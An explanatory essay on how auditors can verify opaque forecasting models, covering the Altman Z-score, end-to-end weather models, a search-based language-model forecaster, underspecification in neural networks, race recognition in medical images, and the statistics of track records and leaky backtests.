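# Verifying opaque forecasting models that choose their own predictive features

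## Forecasters that learn what to look at

A forecaster is a system that takes in information and gives a probability or a range for an unknown outcome, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a company will go bankrupt within the year. Its inputs are the raw data it receives, such as pressure readings, pixels or news text. Its features are the properties of those inputs that the forecast depends on. For a long time, people chose the features. A credit analyst, for example, decided that a certain ratio mattered and wrote it into a formula, where anyone who doubted the forecast could look it up. Many current forecasters learn their features from examples during training, and some also choose which evidence to read. Such a model is usually called opaque if people can run it but can't state which features it uses or how it combines them.

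Lenders, weather services, regulators and auditors still have to decide whether to rely on an opaque model. An auditor here is anyone outside the model's development who tests whether its forecasts can be relied on. Auditors can check a formula by reading it, but they need another way to check an opaque model.

### Three ways to forecast a bankruptcy

In 1968 the finance professor Edward Altman published the Z-score, a formula that sorts manufacturing companies into likely failures and likely survivors. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, recounts how he built it. He drew up a list of 22 financial ratios, mostly ones that were popular in the literature and seemed relevant. He had accounts from 66 manufacturers, half of which had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965. After many computer runs he kept five ratios, guided by significance tests, the correlations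 among the ratios, their predictive accuracy and what he lists as "judgment of the analyst". A statistical procedure called discriminant analysis then set the weights, so that the scores of the two groups lay as far apart as possible. In its convenient form the result is

Z = 1.2 X₁ + 1.4 X₂ + 3.3 X₃ + 0.6 X₄ + 1.0 X₅

where X₁ is working capital, X₂ retained earnings, X₃ earnings before interest and taxes and X₅ sales, each divided by total assets, and X₄ is the market value of the company's shares divided by its liabilities. The bankrupt firms averaged −0.29 and the survivors 5.02. Altman advises treating a score below 1.81 as a sign of distress. Anyone with the accounts can redo the sum and see which ratio pulled it down.

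A neural network can start from the text of the annual report instead. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, it converts each report into a probability of bankruptcy. The training procedure measures the error by comparing that probability with what happened to the company, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over many reports, the operations in the middle of the chain come to respond to whatever patterns of wording reduce the error. Nobody writes those patterns down before or after training. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites work of this kind by Mai and colleagues (2019), which improved bankruptcy prediction with features learned from company disclosures.

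Their own study used the same sort of text, but with features chosen by people. They wrote a dictionary of distress language, covering matters such as funding pressure and broken loan conditions, and used it to compute a score. On companies held back for testing, adding that score to five accounting variables raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.90. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen company that fails above a randomly chosen one that does not.) So using text does not by itself make a forecaster opaque, since it can process thousands of reports using features that a person named.

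Weather forecasting has gone furthest in giving models raw data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes the conventional, hand-designed sequence: operators relate the observations to the variables of a weather model, data assimilation merges them into an estimate of the present atmosphere, the model runs that estimate forward, and a last step corrects the output. Most AI weather models still start from the estimate that data assimilation produces. An end-to-end model instead "constructs its own atmospheric state from raw observations", as *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) puts it. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduces ObsCast, a regional system that takes satellite, radar and station data and uses no physical weather model in training or in operation. *Huracan* (2025)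 claims to present the first end-to-end system with accuracy comparable to the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the field's standard benchmark.

The third kind of forecaster is a language model that searches for its own evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both as it searches. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reproduces almost all of a run by a similar system, built on the small OpenAI model gpt-5-nano. The run answers a question from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, about whether Frontier Group Holdings, the parent of Frontier Airlines, would file for bankruptcy before 1 May 2026. The system searched the web, picked the factors that seemed most important, weighed them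 and arrived at 10%.

The system's factors included a Z-score of 0.38 for Frontier. It had found Altman's formula through a web search and applied it to an airline, although Altman had fitted it on manufacturers and later published a separate version for other industries. The system weighed this score against Frontier's available liquidity of about $889 million. It also counted the lack of a filing by 1 May 2026 as evidence against bankruptcy, although it wrote this in March, at least six weeks before that date.

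In the published arithmetic, the missing filing carried a lot of weight. One stage of the calculation starts from a probability of 46% and applies nine factors, two of which are versions of the missing filing, to reach 8%. Without those two, the result is about 83%. That would be no better a forecast, since several of the signs of distress also repeat one another, but no programmer would have put a fact from the future into a formula. The evidence also varied, because the system answered the question thirty times and searched separately each time.

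### Where the choice changes hands

People choose the event to predict in all of these systems, and data help shape them all, including Altman's. An older case helps show at which step the change comes. In the 1970s, the statistician Leo Breiman worked on a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to determine from a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments) whether it contained chlorine. According to Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, the project used chemists' knowledge of how chlorine appears in a spectrum to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions about any spectrum. An algorithm then built a decision tree by choosing among the questions. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

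| Step | Z-score | Chlorine tree | Neural network on raw data | Language model with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the inputs | people | people | people | the model, at the time of the forecast |
| Writing the candidate features | people | people | training | training, then the model in words |
| Selecting among them | Altman, with statistical tests | algorithm | training | the model |
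| Setting the weights | statistical fit | algorithm | training | the model |

The chlorine tree remained readable after automatic selection because every available question already had a wording and a chemical reason. Models lose this readability when training, rather than people, produces the candidate questions. The searching language model also chooses what to read. Unlike a weather network, it produces sentences about its factors, which can make it look more like the Z-score than it is.

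### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman told the chlorine story to support a larger argument, in which he divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a process that could have produced the data, such as a weighted sum of variables plus random noise, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. They check the model by how well it fits the data. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and test its predictions on cases they held back. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second.

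Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model and apply to nature only if the model resembles it, which the usual checks are too weak to establish. In a simulated problem with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear. Testing on data held back from the fitting is a stricter check. When he tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, he tested the model on two years of held-back data, and it failed because it gave too many false alarms.

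Breiman acknowledged that accurate models can be hard to interpret. In one test, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, misread 3.4% of the letters, while a single tree misread 12.4%. He graded the forest A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, though he also showed that many different models can fit equally well, which makes it unclear which one to try to understand. Later statisticians did not fully accept his division of the field into two cultures. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* agrees with him on open-ended prediction but objects to his dismissal of Bayesian methods, which can also be seen as a way of predicting.

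The 2% have won on the practical question. When the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht taught Breiman's paper in October 2026, his students assumed they would use a neural network for every problem on Breiman's list. In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, Recht (2026) agrees with them, but argues that people wanted the other kind of model because they want more than predictions. If they know how something works, they can work out what it would do in new circumstances. He argues that forecasting culture now reverses this reasoning by treating good predictions as proof that the forecaster understands.

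He has a point, and it matters for verification because a good score is the evidence that the seller of an opaque forecaster has to offer. He is less convincing when he dismisses attempts to read a network's weights. He compares them to understanding a book from the bits of its zip file, but offers no test of that comparison. He proposes that people run experiments, intervening to find out which explanation is right.

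### Scoring a probability

Breiman's test of a model is its accuracy on new cases. For probability forecasts, the most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster that assigns 50% to every event scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

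The score gives forecasters no incentive to misstate their probabilities. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

Two forecasters can both be calibrated and have different scores. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster that gives 30% every day is calibrated, even though its forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Its squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 on rainy days and 0.3² = 0.09 on dry days, so its score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A second forecaster gives 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest. It rains on 60% of the days given 60% and on none of the others, so this forecaster is also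 calibrated, but its score is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.12.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts, a method that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to compare groups of AI agents. The score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often it rained when the forecaster gave that probability. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. A third forecaster, which can tell the same two kinds of day apart but exaggerates, illustrates the difference between miscalibration and resolution.

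| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% on half the days, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 90% on the same half, 10% on the rest | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The exaggerator is badly calibrated and still beats the forecaster that gives 30% every day.

In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents forecast the results of studies they had designed. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities above the observed frequencies, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities below them. The agents read and searched on their own, but their Brier scores were not measurably better than those of a model that saw only the starting paper and the written plans.

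An average score can also hide large differences between cases. *ForecastGym* (2026) sorted the forecasts of four models by whether the evidence available at the time pointed toward what later happened. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.14 when it did (lower is better), and between 0.39 and 0.45 when it pointed the other way, which is much worse than always forecasting 50%. We would expect this gap in any system that follows its evidence, but it means the overall score depends on how often the evidence in the test was misleading.

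### Four claims that a user may want verified

When people ask whether they can trust a forecaster, they may have any of four claims in mind.

An auditor can establish whether the model has been accurate so far by comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes that followed. This requires dated forecasts and an honest count of the results, but no access to the model.

The claim that a model will stay accurate is about conditions that its record does not contain. *Limits to prediction*, a Princeton course text, points out that this is hardly a problem for predicting which stars will explode, because stars do not change their behavior on a human timescale. Companies do change that quickly. The Z-score's false alarms grew over time, even though it still caught between 82% and 94% of failing firms in three later samples, the last from 1997–1999. In the original sample it wrongly flagged one of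 33 surviving firms, but by Altman's account in 2000, as many as 15–20% of all firms scored below 1.81. Evidence that a model will stay accurate therefore has to include either some reason to think that the relation between features and outcome will hold, or monitoring that would detect when it stops holding.

An accurate model can still rely on unacceptable features, and those features can even improve its accuracy. Altman's Z-score includes the ratio of retained earnings to total assets. Retained earnings accumulate over a company's life, so a young firm gets a lower score partly because it is young. Altman acknowledges this and replies that young firms do fail more often. Lenders can decide whether to accept that reason because they can see the ratio in the formula. A neural network trained on annual reports could pick up signs of a company's age without anyone knowing, and its Brier score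 would improve if age predicts failure. To find out, an auditor would have to look inside the model or change its inputs and see how the forecast changes.

The Frontier run shows that the last claim, that the model's explanation is true, raises two questions. The first is whether the stated reasons are right about the world, which a reader can check for the missing filing with a calendar. The second is whether those reasons produced the forecast. Reber and colleagues say they study the reasoning a person reads, whether or not it matches the computation behind it. To test the match, an auditor could remove the item about the filing, run the system again many times, and see whether the probability rises. If it does, the explanation was faithful on that point, and the forecast relied on something nobody could have known in March.

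## Why the model's reasons are unknown

By the reason for a forecast, people may mean an input the forecast depended on, the calculation inside the model, whatever in the world makes a feature predictive, or the explanation the model writes when asked. Knowing one of these often leaves the others unknown. For example, if deleting the item about the missing filing raises the probability in the Frontier run, the auditor knows that the forecast depended on that item, but may not know how the model used it or why it is predictive.

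### Four senses of "reason"

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined a neural network that forecasts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The network used the hospital records of 703,782 patients in the US veterans' health system and estimated, every six hours, the risk of injury within the next 48 hours. The researchers shifted the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The forecasts changed substantially, so the network depended partly on when staff had taken blood and what else they had tested for.

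We can also explain why those inputs predict kidney injury. Most patients have a routine blood panel in the morning, while patients who need closer monitoring may have extra samples taken at other hours, so the hour of a test is a rough sign of how worried the staff are. But this does not tell us how the network combines the hour with its other inputs. Anyone with the weights can trace every calculation, but no number in them is labelled "extra test at night".

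People can also know what a model depends on without knowing why it works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Someone who studied only the model would find the lower risk but not the treatment that caused it.

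A written explanation is the easiest of the four to obtain, but it may be unconnected to the other three. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model explains them. The second model is trained to reproduce explanations that human players gave, so it can give a sensible explanation for a move that the first model chose for other reasons. In the Frontier run, a single system produced both the forecast and the explanation, but the explanation may still not reflect how the system reached the forecast.

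### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A model can be opaque for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical expertise among the people affected, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning itself. A lender could publish its secret formula, and a court that cannot read the published code can appoint an expert who can. Neither step helps much with a large network. The version of the language model BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained has 340 million weights. A person reading one per second, day and night, would need almost eleven years to read them all and would still know little about the model's features.

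Commercial forecasting models often have all of these problems. Access to a model's weights removes the secrecy, but it may not help an auditor identify the features the model uses.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. Even if the developers of the Frontier system published all their code, readers could not reconstruct any one of its thirty runs, because each run searched the web separately. A log of the pages retrieved would fill much of that gap and would be easy to keep, but nobody can yet fully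 explain the algorithm that a large neural network has learned.

Lipton objects that researchers call models "interpretable" without saying what they mean. He separates several properties the word can refer to. One is that a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time, which is true of the Z-score. Another is that each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, which is also true of the Z-score but not of a linear formula with heavily processed inputs. A third is that training provably settles on a unique solution, which holds for linear models but has not been proved for deep networks. Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable, because a linear formula with enough variables can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

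Even a readable weight can mislead, because it depends on which related variables the model includes. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Sometimes the data do not determine a variable's weight.

### Why past data cannot identify the feature

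Suppose two gauges on a river, x₁ upstream and x₂ downstream, have shown the same level every day for ten years. A model forecasts tomorrow's level at a nearby town as

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

where w is some fixed number. Whenever both gauges read x, the forecast is w·x + (1 − w)·x = x, whatever w is. A model that uses only the upstream gauge, one that uses only the downstream gauge and one that averages them have made identical forecasts for ten years, and no score can separate them. Then someone builds a weir between the gauges. The next morning x₁ is 4 metres and x₂ is 2 metres, and the forecast is 2 + 2w, which could be 2 metres, 4 metres or anything between. Another ten years of data from before the weir would not have helped, because each day on which the gauges agree only repeats what the earlier days had already shown.

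The training procedure has the same problem. Suppose the right forecast was always the shared reading. Training shifts the first weight, a, in proportion to the error times x₁, and the second, b, in proportion to the error times x₂. As long as x₁ and x₂ are equal, both weights shift by the same amount, so training brings their sum to 1 but never changes the difference between them. If they start at 0.4 and 0, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the forecast after the weir is 3.4 metres. If they start at 0 and 0.4, the forecast is 2.6 metres. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random, so the forecast depends partly on chance.

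An auditor with query access, meaning the ability to run the model on inputs of their own choice, can find w by entering one pair of unequal readings. That settles what this model will do. Which gauge it ought to follow is a question about the river. (Tools that divide the credit for a forecast among its inputs also need some rule for splitting it between two gauges that agree.)

Real inputs seldom match exactly. When they match closely, the few days on which they differ carry some information, but random error in the outcomes can easily hide it.

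### Many equally good models

Different models can often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A statistician who wants the best formula using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many of them may fit almost equally well while implying different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

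D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their simplest example is a forecast from a fully transparent epidemic model. The model has two parameters, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease (β) and the number of days they remain infectious (D). Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference, not β or D separately. For example, a disease with D = 2 and β = 0.6 and one with D = 20 and β = 0.15 both grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. If nothing else changes, the first has about 1.5% of the population infected at its peak and the second about 30%. Their paper shows two fits that match the early infections identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure's starting value for D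 determined which fit it produced.

D'Amour and colleagues found a case in genetics much like that of the two river gauges. People inherit many genetic variants together, so a formula that predicts a trait from DNA usually keeps one variant from each closely correlated group. The researchers built 1,000 formulas to predict eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from these groups. The formulas were about equally accurate on British participants in the UK Biobank. Their accuracy varied much more on other participants, and a formula's accuracy on the British participants gave little indication of its accuracy on the others (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ordering).

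For neural networks, the researchers retrained the same model several times, changing little more than the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. After confirming that the retrained models scored similarly on an ordinary test, they gave the models a stress test, which checks behavior the ordinary test does not cover.

Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Even on the ordinary photographs, two copies disagreed on 16% of the images on average. Copies of a larger classifier trained on far more data varied less on pixelated images but more on low-contrast ones.

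D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then measured how closely each version's choices followed the actual share of women in each occupation, a feature that many users would object to, in sentences whose wording already settled the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a version's accuracy barely predicted its correlation.

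Fifteen copies of the kidney network also had similar scores, but they differed in how much they relied on the timing of blood tests. When the researchers shifted the times, two copies with different seeds changed their decisions mostly for different patients. Any statement about how much the model relies on timing therefore applies only to a particular copy. In a preliminary test, a version with no access to the time of day predicted equally well, so the developers could have excluded that feature without lowering measured accuracy.

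D'Amour and colleagues held the data and the training objective fixed and still got copies that relied on different features. This counts against Recht's remark that almost everything one would want to interpret lies in the data and the objective. They think their experiments underestimate this variation, because developers also make many other choices that leave accuracy unchanged. The models date from 2020 and are small by present standards, but the argument from the two gauges does not depend on size.

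### A feature that resisted identification

Finding the feature that a particular network uses can be hard even for a team of experts with the model, the data and plenty of time. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this difficulty with networks trained to predict from an X-ray whether patients had reported their race as Asian, Black or White. The task is a clean test because the researchers had the answers and radiologists generally cannot do it, though it does not involve forecasting a future event. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5.

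The researchers then tried to find out how the networks predicted race from the images. Most of their tests checked whether some recorded fact about the patients could predict race without the image.

| Candidate explanation | AUC without the image |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.61 at best |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 (mammogram network: 0.81) |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at best |

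Bone density was another possible explanation, so the researchers capped the brightness of the images to hide the dense bone. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, although they concede that some bone may have remained visible. However, a network trained on data with an equal mix of diseases across groups had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute something, though balancing a dataset usually also makes it smaller, which could itself lower the AUC.

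Damaging the images did not locate the feature either. Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the large structures and kept only fine texture, and the networks still did well on pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. They also divided the images into nine squares. *Reading Race*, the study's preprint (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91 for White patients against the rest. Using only one square gave between 0.60 and 0.88. The published paper calls the result from one square "almost identical" to that from the whole image in most cases, which overstates the match for several squares. Still, the information was clearly in many places at once, so covering one square made little difference. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they were "unable to isolate specific image features" responsible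 for the result.

They also argued that the networks were not picking up local habits in how staff take images, because the results held up at other hospitals. This does not rule out habits that hospitals share. Staff usually take a chest X-ray from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back if the patient is too ill to leave the bed. If the patient groups differ in how often they are X-rayed each way, a network could use that difference at any hospital.

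Later work has found evidence of this kind. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the effect to how the image was taken, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes the viewing position as a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) introduces a tool that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ, and concludes that the race predictions rest largely on non-biological factors. A list of differences is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes one of those differences, because the network may not use every difference the tool finds.

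Results from other kinds of heart and chest imaging are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race less accurately. Any success with race seemed to come through other characteristics that differ between the groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicted race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart, mostly using information from outside the heart, including the fat under the skin and flaws in the image. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the scans but fell when they cropped the scans tightly around it.

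Researchers can identify an attribute associated with a model's predictions without learning why it is predictive. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) identified three visible attributes associated with a higher or lower predicted probability that a patient was Black. One was the height of the collarbones relative to the top of the lungs. The expert panel suspected that viewing position explained the association, since front-to-back images tend to show higher collarbones. On that theory, higher collarbones should have raised the predicted probability, but they lowered it, so the researchers had no explanation for why collarbone height would predict race.

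It is also unclear whether networks that diagnose disease use race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal values. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. They concluded that such networks are likely to use racial cues in their decisions, but the test shows only that the information is present. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* reports that networks trained to detect a single disease encode race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which was not trained to diagnose and so would not have benefited from a racial shortcut. It also cites evidence that gaps in diagnosis between Black and White patients tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

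A more direct test would be to change the racial signal in an image and see whether the diagnosis changes. The 2024 study did something close to this with factors in how the image was taken, and reports that reducing their influence also reduced the network's tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. Researchers would have to isolate any part of the signal that comes from another source before they could change it.

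## How much a track record proves

An auditor can check an opaque model's track record, its past forecasts and their outcomes, without knowing which features the model uses. But the record is a sample, and a model can do well on a sample by luck. How much the record proves depends on how long it is, how the developers collected it, and what information the model had when it made the forecasts.

### How many questions it takes

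Suppose two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions and the auditor compares their squared errors on each one. If the first gives an event 65% and the second gives it 50%, the first does better by 0.1275 when the event happens and worse by 0.1725 when it doesn't. If the event is equally likely to happen or not, the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference over n such questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n, which is the typical size of its chance error.

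By convention, auditors accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two equally good forecasters, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To satisfy both, the real difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the number of questions has to be

n = (2.8 × 0.15 / d)²

| Real difference in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 70 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
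| 0.01 | about 1,760 |
| 0.005 | about 7,060 |

Few language-model forecasters have a record of 1,760 questions. Metaculus scored 297 questions in a tournament for AI forecasters that ran from January to April 2026. At three such tournaments a year, a forecaster would need about two years to reach 1,760, and most developers would have replaced their model by then.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave with 100 cardinals, where one outcome settles 100 questions of the form "Will Cardinal X become Pope?" A forecaster who gives the eventual Pope a higher chance than the others will look good on 100 questions, but the auditor has seen only one conclave. When questions are less closely related, statisticians multiply the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is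 the number of related questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 1,760 to about 4,900.

Related questions also reward boldness. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden fair coin toss determines whether a long series of flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster gives 50% on every flip and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who assumes the series favours heads gives 67% on every flip, and scores 0.22 if that is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. The gambler does worse on average, but if another gambler assumes the opposite, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster in a long contest.

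The result of a presidential election can affect the answers to hundreds of political and economic questions, so a model that bets on the right candidate can score well on many of them at once. Paleka and colleagues do not claim that current models make such bets on purpose. Even without intent, when many models lean in different directions, the top-ranked model may simply have leaned the right way.

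### Rare events

Track records are least informative about rare events. Suppose one model estimates a dam's risk of failure at 1% a year, another estimates it at 3%, and 30 years pass without a failure. The probability of this is 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 if the first model is right and 0.97³⁰ = 0.40 if the second is. An auditor who initially thought the models equally likely to be right would now favour the first by only 65% to 35%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 147 years without a failure. Even a yearly risk of 9% would leave a 6% chance of no failure in 30 years.

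The Brier score, where lower is better, hardly helps to detect errors about rare events. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 3% is three times too high, but it raises the expected score by only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 questions that have a 50% chance and 50 that have a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts all the 5% questions perfectly and gives 50% on the rest scores 0.125. A second forecaster gives 5% on every rare question but lowers its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. It scores about 0.10 overall and so looks better, even though the first forecaster is more useful to someone who only cares about rare events.

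Auditors can sometimes lengthen the record by pooling cases. If owners replaced each dam that failed, a hundred similar dams would produce about 30 failures in 30 years at a yearly risk of 1% and about 90 at 3%, a large enough difference to tell the two risks apart. This only works if the dams are alike and don't all fail in the same flood. For something like a war between nuclear powers, auditors have no similar cases to pool.

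### Tests on past events

The most trustworthy record comes from a live test, in which the forecaster answers questions before anybody knows the outcome. Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so developers often run a backtest instead, in which they ask about past events and try to restrict the forecaster to what people knew beforehand.

Testing a model only on data that was available at the time is harder than it sounds, even if the model uses only company accounts. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer report the original figures. A bankruptcy model tested on those databases would use figures that no lender had at the time.

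Language models bring further problems because they have read so much and can search for more. The choice of questions can also give away the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a developer in 2025 tests a model only on questions that already have an answer, the answer to this one must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that this problem made forecasting unnecessary for at least 3.8% of the questions in a test set published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024, and at least 10% in one published by Tao and colleagues in 2025.

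Those rates are large compared with the differences the tests are supposed to measure. If a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 gets 3.8% of its questions right without having to forecast them, its score falls by almost 0.008. At 10%, its score falls by 0.02.

Questions that a language model writes from old news articles leak more about their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question, from a set by Dai and colleagues, asked whether a dead body would turn up in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the question's existence suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are this specific, though they call the estimate subjective.

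They also measured how accurately a model could answer the questions without forecasting. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the set and tested it on later ones, without giving it any articles. The main text of their paper reports over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%, and the appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, where people write the questions in advance, the same method got only 55% and 59%, against 50% for guessing. This suggests that those questions still contain some wording clues, but far fewer.

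Search engines can leak later knowledge even when the developer sets a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January–September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can also leak later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A developer can filter out pages that mention later events, but it is much harder to remove the influence of those events on how a search engine ranks old pages. The researchers have only suggestive examples of this second kind of leak.

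The training cutoff, the date when a model's training data is supposed to end, is also unreliable. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date instead, which is a firm limit as long as nobody adds newer facts to the model's instructions.

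They acknowledge having no proof that these leaks inflated any published result. The leaks might also leave the models' ranking unchanged if every model benefits equally, but there is no reason to expect that, since a better model may also be better at detecting clues.

### The best of many attempts

A backtest without leaks can still mislead if the developer tried many models and reported the best. If each of K unrelated models has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95ᴷ. That is 40% for ten models and over 99% for a hundred.

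Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, confirmed this with simulated market returns that contained nothing to predict. In each of 1,000 simulations, he picked the trading strategy with the most extreme t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. A t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as significant. He then tested the chosen strategy on later data he had not used to choose it.

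| Strategies tried | Chance that the best looks significant | Its average t-statistic (ignoring sign) | The same strategy on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 40.2% | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2.79 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3.48 | 0.80 |

On later data, the winner of a thousand did no better than a strategy picked without looking. (Pure chance gives an average of about 0.80 when the sign is ignored.)

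Testing many variations of one model can still produce a misleadingly good result, though developers might argue that the variations should not count as separate attempts. Nikolopoulos tuned a single type of model with 400 settings, whose results were so similar that, by a standard measure, they amounted to about three independent attempts. The best setting still looked significant in 88% of the simulations, but in under 5% on later data.

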